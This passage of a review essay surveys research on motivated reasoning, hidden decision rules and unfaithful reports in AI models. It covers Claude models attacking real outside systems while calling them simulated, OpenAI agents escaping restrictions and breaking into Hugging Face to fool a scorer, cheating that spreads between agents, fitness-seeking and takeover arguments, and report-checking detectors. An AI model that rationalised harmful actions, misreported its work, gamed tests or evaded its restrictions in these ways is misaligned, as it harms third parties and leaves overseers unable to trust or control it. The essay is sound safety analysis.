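Howe and Carroll distinguish motivated reasoning from *unfaithful* reasoning, where the written reasoning doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. A model could accurately report distorted thinking. This distinction matters for the theory that reward can bend beliefs, which Astral Codex Ten illustrated with the unnoticed lion. Howe and Carroll's experiment shows that reward bent what the model wrote, but not whether it also bent what the model internally represented as true. The written reasoning sometimes led a smaller monitor to approve answers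 that broke the principles.

Howe and Carroll tested one small model and ran each experiment once. All of their training data pushed the model in one direction. They doubt any leading developer would allow this, and they don't know what would happen if only 5% of the data pushed that way. The model could also answer these questions without reasoning, so its written argument didn't have to be sound. Rationalizing might be harder in a long calculation, because a distorted step would often make the result wrong.

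### A hidden rule about loans

*Do models say what they learn?* (2025), a preliminary study, looked more closely at what a model leaves out. The experimenters invented loan applicants, each with an age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses. They asked Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, to reason about whether each applicant would repay a $5,000 loan and then recommend approval or rejection. But RL rewarded the model for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American.

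The model learned this rule within about 150 training steps. On 2,000 new applications, its recommendations matched the rule about 99.5% of the time. It mentioned nationality in 43.9% of its responses, barely more than the 42.8% before training, and usually when restating the application. It never gave nationality as a reason.

The reasons the model gave changed with the applicant's nationality. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, a 65-year-old administrator spent $1,090 a year more than he earned. When he was listed as Canadian, the model called the deficit a minor concern and the loan small compared with his income. When he was listed as American, it called the loan a significant portion of his income and the risk of default relatively high. An honest loan officer might reach either view, but errors of judgement would not line up with nationality almost every time.

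A model can also name the right factor and still reason backwards from the conclusion. The experimenters trained the model on another rule, which was to approve only applicants who spent more than they earned. The model often discussed income and expenses, and a judge model counted this as stating the factor behind the decision. Yet it treated a surplus of $90 as too small to support more debt and a deficit of $940 as insignificant. Each explanation sounds tolerable by itself, so a reader would notice the problem only by comparing them.

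The experimenters then tested whether the written reasoning affected the recommendation. They took 1,200 responses whose reasoning didn't mention nationality, switched the nationality in the application, kept the old reasoning and asked the model for a new recommendation. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, so the model was relying mostly on the written reasoning, which already favoured or disfavoured the applicant.

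A reader suggested in a comment that the model had made its decision before it started writing and was using the reasoning as a convenient record of it. When the experimenters let the model continue reasoning after the switch, 75% of the recommendations stayed the same. Nationality shaped the argument either way, but it is harder to establish from the text whether the decision came first.

The model may have omitted nationality without trying to hide anything. RL can strengthen only what a model already sometimes writes, and this model never cited nationality as a reason. Its earlier training as a chatbot may also have discouraged it from doing so. But it also rarely cited most of the other attributes after learning rules based on them, including some a lender might reasonably consider, such as occupation.

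### Looking inside before the reasoning starts

Mirtaheri and Belkin (*Catching rationalization in the act*, 2026) examined models' internal activity to find out whether they lean towards an answer before writing anything. They gave three small open models multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, science, algebra and everyday life. They asked each question once without a hint, and once for each possible answer with a hint pointing to that answer. The hint was an expert's opinion, a hidden label marking the answer as correct, or an earlier answer that appeared to be the model's own.

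A response counted as *motivated* if the model picked the hinted answer but had picked a different one without the hint. A *resistant* response kept the original answer despite the hint, and an *aligned* one gave the hinted answer both times. Models seldom switched to an answer that the hint hadn't suggested, so the changes were not just random. The apparent earlier answer influenced models most and the hidden label least. Models resisted hints most often in algebra and switched to the hinted answer much more often on everyday questions, perhaps because no calculation contradicted the hint.

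Following an expert's advice can be sensible, but presenting the result as independent reasoning is misleading, so Mirtaheri and Belkin kept only the responses that didn't mention the hint. They then trained *probes*, small programs that predict something about a model from its internal activity, to tell motivated responses from aligned ones. For comparison, they had GPT-5-nano attempt the same task using the question, the hint and the full chain of thought.

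A probe using only the activity before the first word of reasoning did about as well as GPT-5-nano. A probe using the activity at the end did better, though by less for Llama than for the other two models.

Mirtaheri and Belkin also used probes of the models' activity to predict motivated responses in advance when the data included resistant ones. The probes ranked a random motivated case above a random case of another kind 65% to 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' activity thus helped predict whether a response would be motivated, but the predictions were far from certain.

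This doesn't prove that the models had already decided. A model that is unsure of an answer is probably easier to sway, and a probe might detect that uncertainty instead of a decision. Mirtaheri and Belkin don't know which features their probes use or whether those features cause the behaviour.

Mirtaheri and Belkin also tracked the hint through the reasoning. When Qwen answered general-knowledge questions with an expert's hint, a probe could identify the hinted answer 99% of the time at the start of the reasoning. The probe's accuracy fell in the middle to close to the 25% expected from guessing, then rose to 95% near the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. But probes could often identify the hint even when the model rejected it, so detecting the hint doesn't show that the model followed it.

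*Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs* (2026) also found evidence that models from three families wrote reasoning to justify answers they had already reached. Both studies used questions that a model can often answer immediately, so neither provides much evidence about long tasks.

### Whether errors scatter on longer tasks

If some goal were bending a model's reasoning, one might expect its errors on a task to resemble one another from run to run. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, found that errors instead become less consistent as models reason for longer. They gave models the same tasks many times and divided the error into two parts:

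error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is the gap between the model's average answer and the right answer. *Variance* is the average squared distance between the model's answers and their average. Hägele and colleagues use *error-incoherence* to mean the share of the total error that comes from variance.

Suppose two agents have each finished 60% of a job and report their progress in four separate runs:

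| | Reports | Average | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Variance's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 50, 55, 65, 70 | 60 | 0 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 100% |
| Agent B | 66, 68, 68, 70 | 68 | 64 | 2 | 66 | 3% |

The agents are about equally inaccurate, but averaging A's reports gives the right figure, while averaging B's gives a figure eight points too high. When Hägele and colleagues combined answers from OpenAI's o4-mini, the variance likewise shrank in proportion to the number of answers, but the bias stayed the same.

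The tests covered Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, software problems and questions about AI safety, generally with at least 30 runs per question. Variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, but that does not fully explain the increase. On the same science or software question, longer runs had less consistent errors than shorter ones, although accuracy was similar.

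The effect of model size was mixed. Among the Qwen3 models, the errors of larger models were more consistent on easy questions and, less clearly, more scattered on the hardest. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks of increasing size to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias and variance both fell as the networks grew, but bias fell faster.

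Variance's share of a model's error can therefore rise even when bias and variance both fall. If bias² falls from 64 to 16 and variance falls from 36 to 18, total error falls from 100 to 34, but variance's share rises from 36% to 53%.

These results conflict less with Howe and Carroll's than they appear to. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear targets, where they believe training had rewarded roughly the right thing. They distinguish between a model failing to meet its training objective and the objective failing to match what the designers wanted. They worry that when the objective is badly specified, this mismatch will come to account for most of the error as models improve. Howe and Carroll deliberately created such a mismatch, as did the loan experimenters.

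The measure has also drawn criticism. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) argues that the technical meaning of "incoherence" gets confused with the ordinary one. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the Hot Mess paper, replied to critics that he trusts simple measurements more than thought experiments for predicting how future systems will behave.

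The distinction matters a great deal for false reports. Suppose an agent that has finished 60% of its work reports 60% in nine runs out of ten and 100% in the other. Its average report is 64%, so its squared bias is 16 and its variance is 144. Variance makes up 90% of the error, even though every false report overstates the agent's progress. More generally, if an agent inflates a fraction p of its reports by the same amount and is otherwise accurate, variance makes up a fraction 1 − p of the error, so the agent looks more incoherent when its false reports are rarer.

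A high share of variance in a model's errors therefore doesn't rule out motivated reasoning, so researchers also need to look at which way the errors go. A low share doesn't prove motivated reasoning either, because a model that has learned the wrong date for a battle will give that date every time.

### Claude and the simulated internet

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents involving much more capable models, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. In each exercise, the model had to find a secret piece of text on a target machine. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

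Anthropic first described three of the incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It thought then that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named "motivated reasoning" as one of two faults in the models. In September, Anthropic withdrew its July explanation, which had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. The September assessment calls the fault named in August "biased reasoning", meaning that the models interpreted evidence selectively in ways that justified their actions.

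The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which was supposed to break into a fictional company. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to enter a real security company's database.

Early on, the model wrote that PyPI's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet". In its next step it reasoned that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not acceptable, then concluded that the internet was probably simulated. When security scanners installed the package, the model took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

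Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the incident, without the rest of the record. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, but the model had clearly said so about only 1% during the incident. An unreleased research model in another incident spent much longer testing whether its surroundings were real. Separate copies of that model judged 66% of its evidence to be signs of a real system, compared with 31% in the original run.

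These gaps don't by themselves show that the reasoning was motivated. The original models had read that they had no internet access, while the copies saw each result without that context. A model with good reason to expect a simulation should need more evidence to conclude otherwise. Suppose a model starts out 99% sure it is in a simulation, and each new observation is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Someone with no prior opinion would favour the real internet after seeing any one of these observations. If the observations are independent, the model should still favour a simulation after six of them, when the odds are 99 to 64, and change its mind only after the seventh, when they are 99 to 128.

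But a reasonable inference should get closer to the truth as evidence accumulates, and Mythos 5's got further from it. Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after deciding to upload the package, the model acknowledged that they might in up to about 88% of its answers. That share fell to about 15% by the model's 250th action, and was close to zero by the time it published the package, around action 1,400.

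The model's answers also depended on things that were irrelevant to whether the internet was real. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to ordinary questions, but in 27% when Anthropic described the question as a private note that operators would not read. When it admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it backed away from the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it first put the chance that its target was real at 5%, but when challenged it called that figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2%.

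The model's stated doubts also had little effect on what it did. Anthropic replayed the moment just before the model committed to the upload and added signs that the internet was real. In about 88% of replays, up from 11%, the model then said that the target might be real, but it took actions outside the exercise about 45% of the time with or without the added signs. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet prevented the planned upload in every replay. Even then, the model looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of them. It seems to have carried on as long as the evidence allowed it to call the target simulated.

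The research model's evidence was more mixed, since some results did look artificial. But Anthropic also replayed parts of the model's run with an added instruction that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In replays from the point where the original target had shut down, the model gave up within four turns every time. In replays from its later deliberation about whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns 40% of the time. This suggests that the pressure to finish contributed to the attack, although the test measured whether the model stopped, not what it concluded about its surroundings.

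When Anthropic asked the research model whether its reasoning had been biased, its answer was always at least a partial yes. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the question described the bias first and models' answers often follow a user's suggestion, as Avena and colleagues found with probability problems.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that a company was real but assumed the exercise covered it, because the company was reachable from the exercise network and shared the fictional target's name. The model almost never questioned this assumption. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. This looks more like a careless inference than an attempt to defend a fixed conclusion.

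The instructions explain why Mythos 5 began by assuming a simulation, but not why its answers changed when it thought no operator would read them. Motivated reasoning is the better explanation, though it doesn't require a hidden belief that the internet was real. Using tools that interpret the model's internal activity, Anthropic found signs of such a belief in 44 of the 234 actions where the model called its surroundings simulated. These tools can produce made-up explanations, and Anthropic treats the result as only weak evidence.

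It is less clear what led the model to its conclusion. Anthropic found biased reasoning in its RL training records, but it did not become more common as training went on, which is some evidence that the scores did not directly reward it. Anthropic suspects that momentum played a part. A reminder about the limits of the exercise stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when the model had just read it, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns since. Likewise, the hint with the strongest effect in Mirtaheri and Belkin's study was an answer that seemed to be the model's own. A model may defend a conclusion mainly because its own earlier text already assumes it.

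The copying theory could also explain momentum, since people often defend decisions they have already made. Dash and colleagues' persona experiments also show that models can reproduce biased judgements. When Anthropic compared models, it found that biased reasoning had generally become less common across its released models, and that Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 had the lowest rates on a new test. This gives little support to the idea that such bias must persist as systems improve.

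## What these tendencies would mean for safety

When an AI system writes faulty software, someone usually finds out because a test fails or a user complains. Mistakes in AI safety research can go unnoticed for much longer, since much of that research concerns systems that nobody has built yet. Greenblatt argues in his April 2026 post for Redwood Research that apparent-success-seeking is therefore especially harmful to safety. A model that tries hardest where someone can check its work will help more with making AI capable than with controlling it.

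Capability researchers can often run an experiment and see whether a benchmark score goes up. Safety researchers run experiments too, but they must also work out, for example, whether a method that works on today's models will work on far more capable ones, and experts often disagree about that. Suppose AI could make both kinds of research ten times as fast, but sloppy work wastes 10% of the output in capability research and 40% in safety research. Capability research would then go nine times as fast and safety research only six times as fast, so safety would fall behind.

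Greenblatt gives no such figures, and he thinks the present difference is probably modest. He expects it to grow because companies will first fix the faults that cost them money, such as agents that leave a customer's program unfinished. If companies do this with better training data on programming, safety research may gain little, but teaching models to try hard at everything would help both programming and safety research. There is some evidence that sloppy work gets through where checking is hard. On Ren and colleagues' chemistry problems, AI judges missed more than half of the shortcuts. But those problems had known answers, and many questions in safety research don't, so we can only guess how large the effect is there.

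Sloppiness also creates a risk that doesn't depend on this comparison. If a model accomplishes less than it could, developers need a more capable model to get the same amount of useful safety research, and a more capable model can do more damage.

### Handing the research to AI

Greenblatt expects AI companies to hand over nearly all safety research to AI systems once the systems reach a certain level of capability, and probably to do so in a hurry. The hope is that the first systems to do this research will make their successors safer, and that those will do the same for the next generation. But judging whether a successor is safe is itself an open-ended task, and the results are hard to check. If the first systems only appear to succeed, people will receive reassuring reports about the next ones, and nobody will be well placed to correct those reports. Mallen, in Redwood Research's *Risk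 from fitness-seeking AIs*, compares the result to a Potemkin village, an impressive front with little behind it.

A recent investigation gives some idea of what it is like to rely on AI for such work. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined how OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They had six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long. They gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the break-in.

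The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to understand and often didn't highlight the most important findings. They made errors that Wijk and colleagues took some time to catch, and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. The investigators think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. They noticed no lies by the agents, but weren't confident they would have detected one. Yet without AI, they couldn't have done a similar investigation in the time they had.

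The investigators worked from seven questions agreed with OpenAI, checked what they could of the agents' analysis and warned readers about what they couldn't check. If such work were handed over to agents entirely, there might be nobody to check it. But the episode doesn't show that the agents were trying to look successful, because a lack of skill can also produce a confusing report with mistakes.

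### Honest mistakes

One reply to Greenblatt is that honest mistakes may be a more serious problem than cutting corners. A system that cuts corners also does so on fairly easy tasks, where people can catch it. Even if developers fixed this and their systems tried hard at everything, the systems might still be unable to solve the hardest safety problems, and might produce wrong answers that looked right both to people and to the systems themselves.

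Greenblatt's own experience supports part of this reply. When he asked a model whether it had finished, it typically admitted that it hadn't, but a system can't admit an error it is unaware of. A second AI may not help much either if it has the same misconception. Suppose 20 results out of 100 are wrong. If a reviewer catches 80% of the errors, four remain. If the reviewer shares the misconception behind 10 of the errors, it misses those 10 and catches 80% of the others, so 12 remain.

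On the other hand, a system that makes honest mistakes isn't trying to make ones a reviewer will miss, but training that rewards approval tends to favour such mistakes. Training can also blur the distinction between honest mistakes and attempts to get past a reviewer. If a grader approves a convincing but wrong argument, a model may learn to produce such arguments without representing them as wrong. Greenblatt allows for this when he says that future systems may not know their work is poor. The reply is therefore compatible with his warning about a handover, and it implies that better motives alone wouldn't make a handover safe.

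### From seeking approval to taking control

Greenblatt's post has an appendix, written mostly by Mallen, that describes a more direct danger. Companies may start training models on long real-world projects, partly to stop them from cutting corners. Scores would then depend on how the work looked weeks or months later, including whether anyone had discovered cheating. A model trained this way could learn to optimize for how its work looks over longer periods. It would then have an incentive to tamper with records or with the software that scores it, and eventually to stop people from interfering.

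Mallen's later essay for Redwood Research covers a wider family of motives, which he calls *fitness-seeking*. A fitness-seeking system aims to do well by whatever standard training used, such as getting a high score or being chosen for release. He considers such systems safer than *schemers*, which hide a long-term goal that requires power over the world. Developers can satisfy many fitness-seekers using few resources. One copy may also report another, because each pursues its own score. Since a fitness-seeker has to act during its current task, it will probably misbehave where people can see it.

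Mallen still sees several ways this could lead to disaster. One copy might adopt a long-term goal, perhaps by chance, and pass it to others through shared notes or memory. Because fitness-seekers are easy to satisfy, a hostile person or another AI system could also get their help by promising a reward. Finally, a system might take control to guarantee its own score.

On the last route, a system tries to seize control even though people could easily give it the score it wants. Suppose it has a 99% chance of getting that score by cooperating. If seizing control would guarantee the score and a failed attempt would lose it, trying is worthwhile only if the attempt has more than a 99% chance of working. This fits Mallen's view that the danger arises mainly in systems far more capable than today's, though he also has doubts about whether systems that powerful would still be fitness-seekers.

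But a system with a small goal, such as a passing score, may take large risks when honest work is unlikely to achieve it. If honest work has a 1% chance of passing and a desperate attempt to cheat has a 5% chance, cheating is the better choice for a system whose only goal is the score.

Greenblatt adds that developers could make matters worse by choosing training methods based on how well the finished models behave. This favours models that cheat where training rewards it but behave well when developers are looking. Both a schemer and a fairly harmless model that had learned to cheat only in training would fit that description, so developers couldn't tell from good behaviour in use which one they had.

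### The case for not worrying

Some people who doubt that AI will destroy humanity accept much of this account but find it reassuring. They expect training and commercial pressure to produce systems that flatter, bluff and save effort. Such systems would be misaligned, but people with these faults rarely try to conquer the world. Conquest is extremely difficult and dangerous, and planning it would use resources that a system could devote to pleasing its users. The sceptics therefore expect training to favour systems with smaller ambitions.

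On this view, the unreliability of AI systems also offers some protection. Progress would be slow in fields where results are hard to check, because systems would learn to produce results that look impressive but are worthless. Terrorists who relied on such a system might get a weapon that doesn't work and be told that it does.

The point about ambition is reasonable, and Mallen makes a similar one. The point about progress is weaker, because AI capability research is among the easier kinds to check, and Kinniment and colleagues' November 2026 update found that models were rapidly getting better at the skills this research requires. Mallen accepts that sloppy AI could help if it slowed development and people used the extra time to do the safety work themselves. An unreliable assistant would frustrate careless terrorists, but those who could test its work would discover that it was faulty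 and ask again.

People who hold this view don't expect things to go well either. They worry that governments and companies relying on such systems will see every measure improve while real conditions get worse. They claim only that this would fall short of extinction. That claim assumes that systems with modest goals will also use modest means, and the break-in at Hugging Face is a good test of that assumption.

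### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. According to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), some of them got around these restrictions, left messages for one another on an internal system and reached the internet. Without any human directing them, they then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, where they obtained some private data.

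About 1,200 agents used the main message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most ran an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and roughly 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out a general way to produce the answers to the test, contrary to early reports that they were looking for those answers. But the agents believed that the scorer would read their records and fail them for cheating, so most of them attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. The real scorer made no such check, so they could have submitted their answers days earlier.

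The reassuring argument is partly right about this case. The agents were trying to pass a test, and they discussed altering their records to fool the automated scorer, not people. They were also unreliable. They misunderstood the scoring and interfered with one another's work, and some refused to take part in the attack. Fortune (2026) reported that experts considered the incident far from the worst misbehaviour that safety researchers fear.

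But laziness didn't keep the agents from doing harm. They spent days on difficult work that could not improve their scores, and they attacked another company even though their goal was modest. This is evidence against the assumption that small goals lead only to small offences. It is much weaker evidence about whether such systems could or would take over the world, which would be far harder than breaking into one company and would require them to resist people actively trying to stop them.

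The test conditions also made trouble more likely, because OpenAI had left out some of the safeguards it uses in its public products. It later found that using ChatGPT's instructions and software could make similar attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times rarer in the same kind of test.

### Can one tendency explain both?

In the article where Bengio described reward hacking as a kind of laziness, Nolan called the break-in a more extreme version of the same behaviour. Skipping files avoids work, while the break-in took days of it, but the comparison makes sense if both kinds of agent were trying to appear successful.

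An agent that always chooses whatever gives it the best chance of a good score would skip work when the grader can't verify the result and persist when the grader can. At the end of a long review, it can claim to have read every file, and the claim may go unchecked. In OpenAI's test, the agent had to submit a secret piece of text, so an empty claim would score nothing.

Some of the evidence fits. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that complex cheating, such as searching for hidden files or grading code, had become more common during one of the research model's training runs, and that training had then reinforced it. GPT-5.6 Sol displayed both failings. It took part in the break-in, and on OverclaimBench it often skipped files and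 misled readers about having done so.

However, the desire for a good score doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some deliberately risked failing their own tasks to find out something useful to the others. A few already expected to fail, so they had little to lose by helping, but that doesn't explain why they chose to help. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised messages were a side effect of training agents to work in teams. It names four causes of the incident: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. The last two don't follow from wanting to look successful.

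An explanation that accounts for both too little work and too much risks fitting any result. A better test would give one model the same task under two graders, one that verifies the result and one that reads only the model's report. If the explanation is right, the model should persist under the first and take shortcuts under the second. Højmark and colleagues varied what copies of o3 believed about the grader, but they didn't measure how hard the copies worked.

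### Cheating that spreads

In the Hugging Face incident, one agent hesitated because it thought it might lack permission, then continued when another agent told it to go ahead. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied how agents influence one another in 17 controlled experiments, with 20,111 agents running six leading models. That total counts an agent once for each round it worked. Vaid fixed the design and predictions before each experiment.

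The agents received programming problems from ImpossibleBench. One visible test in each problem was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The agents were told not to tamper with the tests or write special code to pass them, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer that the test expected.

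Only 7% of agents running GPT-5.6-luna cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of every member's code, which software labelled as accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. With that sentence, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, while only 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it.

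Once the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In a later experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats that agents saw:

| Model | No cheats | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw one. Vaid tested no other Anthropic model. He cites a 2026 study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the difference may depend on the version or the task.

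Agents that see another agent's cheat might copy it because the "accepted" label makes cheating look allowed, or because the code shows them how to do it. Both seem to matter. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, so the label had an effect, but most agents still copied the code. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too.

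The habit sometimes carried over to new work. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though that problem's record was empty. Among agents that had first seen an empty record, 32% did. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32% respectively, so most of the effect disappeared.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent cheated in every round. How far cheating spread depended on the problem. On the first of two problems, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2%. On the second problem, none of the other 3,055 agents cheated.

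These experiments support part of Mallen's worry by showing that misconduct can spread among models without further training. But Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and every task was a programming problem whose tests no honest solution could pass. Copying a trick that passes a test is also very different from adopting another agent's long-term goal.

### How researchers grade the evidence

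Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that might contribute to people losing control of AI, including reward hacking, strategic deception and self-preservation. Three of the researchers separately rated each study on whether it measured the property, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would apply outside the test. They settled disagreements by majority vote.

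If a study failed on any of these questions, they called its evidence speculative. Otherwise, if the study found the property, they called its evidence "highly plausible" when most of its ratings were good and "weakly plausible" when most called for caution. The labels describe the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of a disaster.

Reward hacking was rated weakly plausible, based on two studies. The evidence included models that went from gaming a score in simple ways to tampering directly with their reward, and standard countermeasures didn't fully stop this. But the tampering was rare, and the studies hadn't confirmed that it would arise under natural conditions. Five other properties received the same grade, and none received a higher one. No study scored well on whether its results would apply outside the test.

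Uuk and colleagues stopped looking for studies in August 2025, so they did not grade the Hugging Face incident or Vaid's experiments. The incident weakens the objection about artificial tests, since the agents broke into a real company's systems. But it is a single case, and the agents were trying to pass a test, not to gain lasting power. Even much better evidence of reward hacking wouldn't establish that people will lose control of AI systems. Uuk and colleagues didn't combine their grades into an overall estimate, because nobody has a validated account of how the properties interact.

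They also left out cases where people lose control by handing over decisions they can no longer judge. Their grades therefore don't cover what Mallen considers the main near-term danger, which is that AI systems will do safety research badly and make it look good. That could happen even if no system resisted human control.

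## What designers and overseers can do

Some remedies catch a false report after an agent has written it, so they can work regardless of what caused the error. Others change the task, the instructions or the training, and their success depends much more on which explanation of the failings is right.

### Checking reports against records

The most direct remedy is to compare each report with the agent's log. Yang and colleagues followed their survey of unfaithful reports by building a detector, called FaithDetector, to do this. It uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which works through a report in three steps:

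1. It picks out the claims that someone could check.
2. It compares each claim with the log of what the agent did before writing the report.
3. It judges whether the log supports the claim, and gives its evidence and reasons.

The detector's instructions are based on the kinds of false claim that developers had complained about. For example, it checks whether a test result belongs to the version of the software that the report describes. It has no access to anything that happened after the report, so it can't rely on a user's later complaint. For comparison, Yang and colleagues gave the same model the same reports and logs and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

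They scored both methods with a measure called *macro-F1*. It starts from *precision*, the share of flagged claims that really are unfaithful, and *recall*, the share of unfaithful claims that the method flags. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

FaithDetector had a precision of 90.93% and a recall of 86.98% on unfaithful claims, which gives an F1 of 88.91%. Its F1 on faithful claims was 97.21%. The average of the two F1 scores, called macro-F1, was 93.06%, compared with 80.42% for the simple question. Macro-F1 gives both kinds of claim equal weight, even though most claims were faithful.

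The test covered 2,356 claims, and the published rates imply these counts:

| | FaithDetector | Simple question |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught (of 484) | 421 | 289 |
| Unfaithful claims missed | 63 | 195 |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged | 42 | 78 |

In one case, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user scrolls down, but the list had a "Load more" button instead. FaithDetector flagged the mismatch and the simple question didn't. But FaithDetector can also be too strict. It rejected a claim that installing some software had created a certain file, because the agent hadn't checked for the file, although such an installation normally creates it.

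About a fifth of the claims in this test were unfaithful. If agents became more honest and only 5% of their claims were unfaithful, a larger share of the detector's alarms would be false, even with the same error rates. Out of 1,000 claims, it would catch about 43 of the 50 unfaithful ones and wrongly flag about 21 faithful ones, so about a third of its alarms would be false. Developers might then start to ignore its alarms.

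Overseers can use FaithDetector without knowing why an agent made a false claim, but they need a complete log, including the work of any subagents. FaithDetector also can't make an agent do more work, since an agent that skips half the files and says so has reported faithfully.

Using such a detector as a grader in training would be riskier, because agents might learn to make false claims that it misses. Yang and colleagues cite an AI system trained to predict how software would respond to an agent's actions. It learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised the scores a judge gave them without making them more accurate.

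Rewarding only the absence of false claims could also teach agents to report very little. One agent claimed to have added a tooltip in seven places, but in one it had added only some supporting code. A good correction would flag that place and keep the rest of the claim, because withdrawing all of it would hide real progress. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest scoring the report separately from the task and checking that the score distinguishes faithful reports from overstated and overcautious ones. They haven't tested whether training on such scores works.

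### Making shortcuts harder or forbidding them

If a system takes shortcuts to save effort, it should take fewer when they require more effort. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, tested this with Wordle, a game where the player has a few attempts to guess a five-letter word. They put the answer in a file the model could open, and made the file harder to reach over six levels. At the easiest level, the instructions gave the file's location. At the hardest, they encrypted the file, hid it among many others and put the key in a separate folder.

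Five models each played 30 times at every level, and they read the answer less often as it became harder to reach. Two of them, Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5, read it every time at the easiest level and never at any other.

This is what the theory of limited computing power predicts, but it isn't strong evidence for the theory. A model that looked for the file and failed to find it would produce the same result as one that skipped the search as not worthwhile. The standard instructions also didn't forbid reading other files, so opening a file the model had just been told about wasn't really cheating.

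Hiding a shortcut may also stop working once a model finds it. In another experiment, three models played ten games in a row and could remember the earlier ones. Once a model had looked up an answer, it almost always did so again in later games. More capable models will probably find hidden files more easily, so making the answers inaccessible is safer than hiding them.

Roth and colleagues also varied the instructions. All five models cheated less when told to follow the rules, and less still when told not to use hacks or unintended behaviour, but cheating never stopped completely. Pressuring the models made little difference, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated less when told the stakes were higher.

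Ren and colleagues tested four versions of a stronger warning on three leading models, using hard science problems. One version listed the forbidden shortcuts, and another asked the model to state its plan first and mark each key step as derived or guessed. Every version let the model decline a problem it couldn't solve rigorously, because a model without that option might hide its shortcuts.

| | Standard instructions | Strictest warning |
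|---|---|---|
| Solutions with a shortcut | 22.3% | 6.9% |
| Problems declined | 0% | 22.5% |
| Answers marked correct | 41.5% | 33.3% |
| Correct answers without a shortcut | 34.7% | 31.3% |

Ren and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that most of the lost score had come from shortcuts and that the models couldn't have solved those problems properly. The share of answers marked correct fell by 8.2 percentage points, of which 4.8 came from shortcuts and 3.4 from sound solutions. About two-fifths of the loss was therefore sound solutions that the warning had discouraged. In physics, where few shortcuts had led to correct answers, one version of the warning cut sound correct answers from 26.7% to 20.9%.

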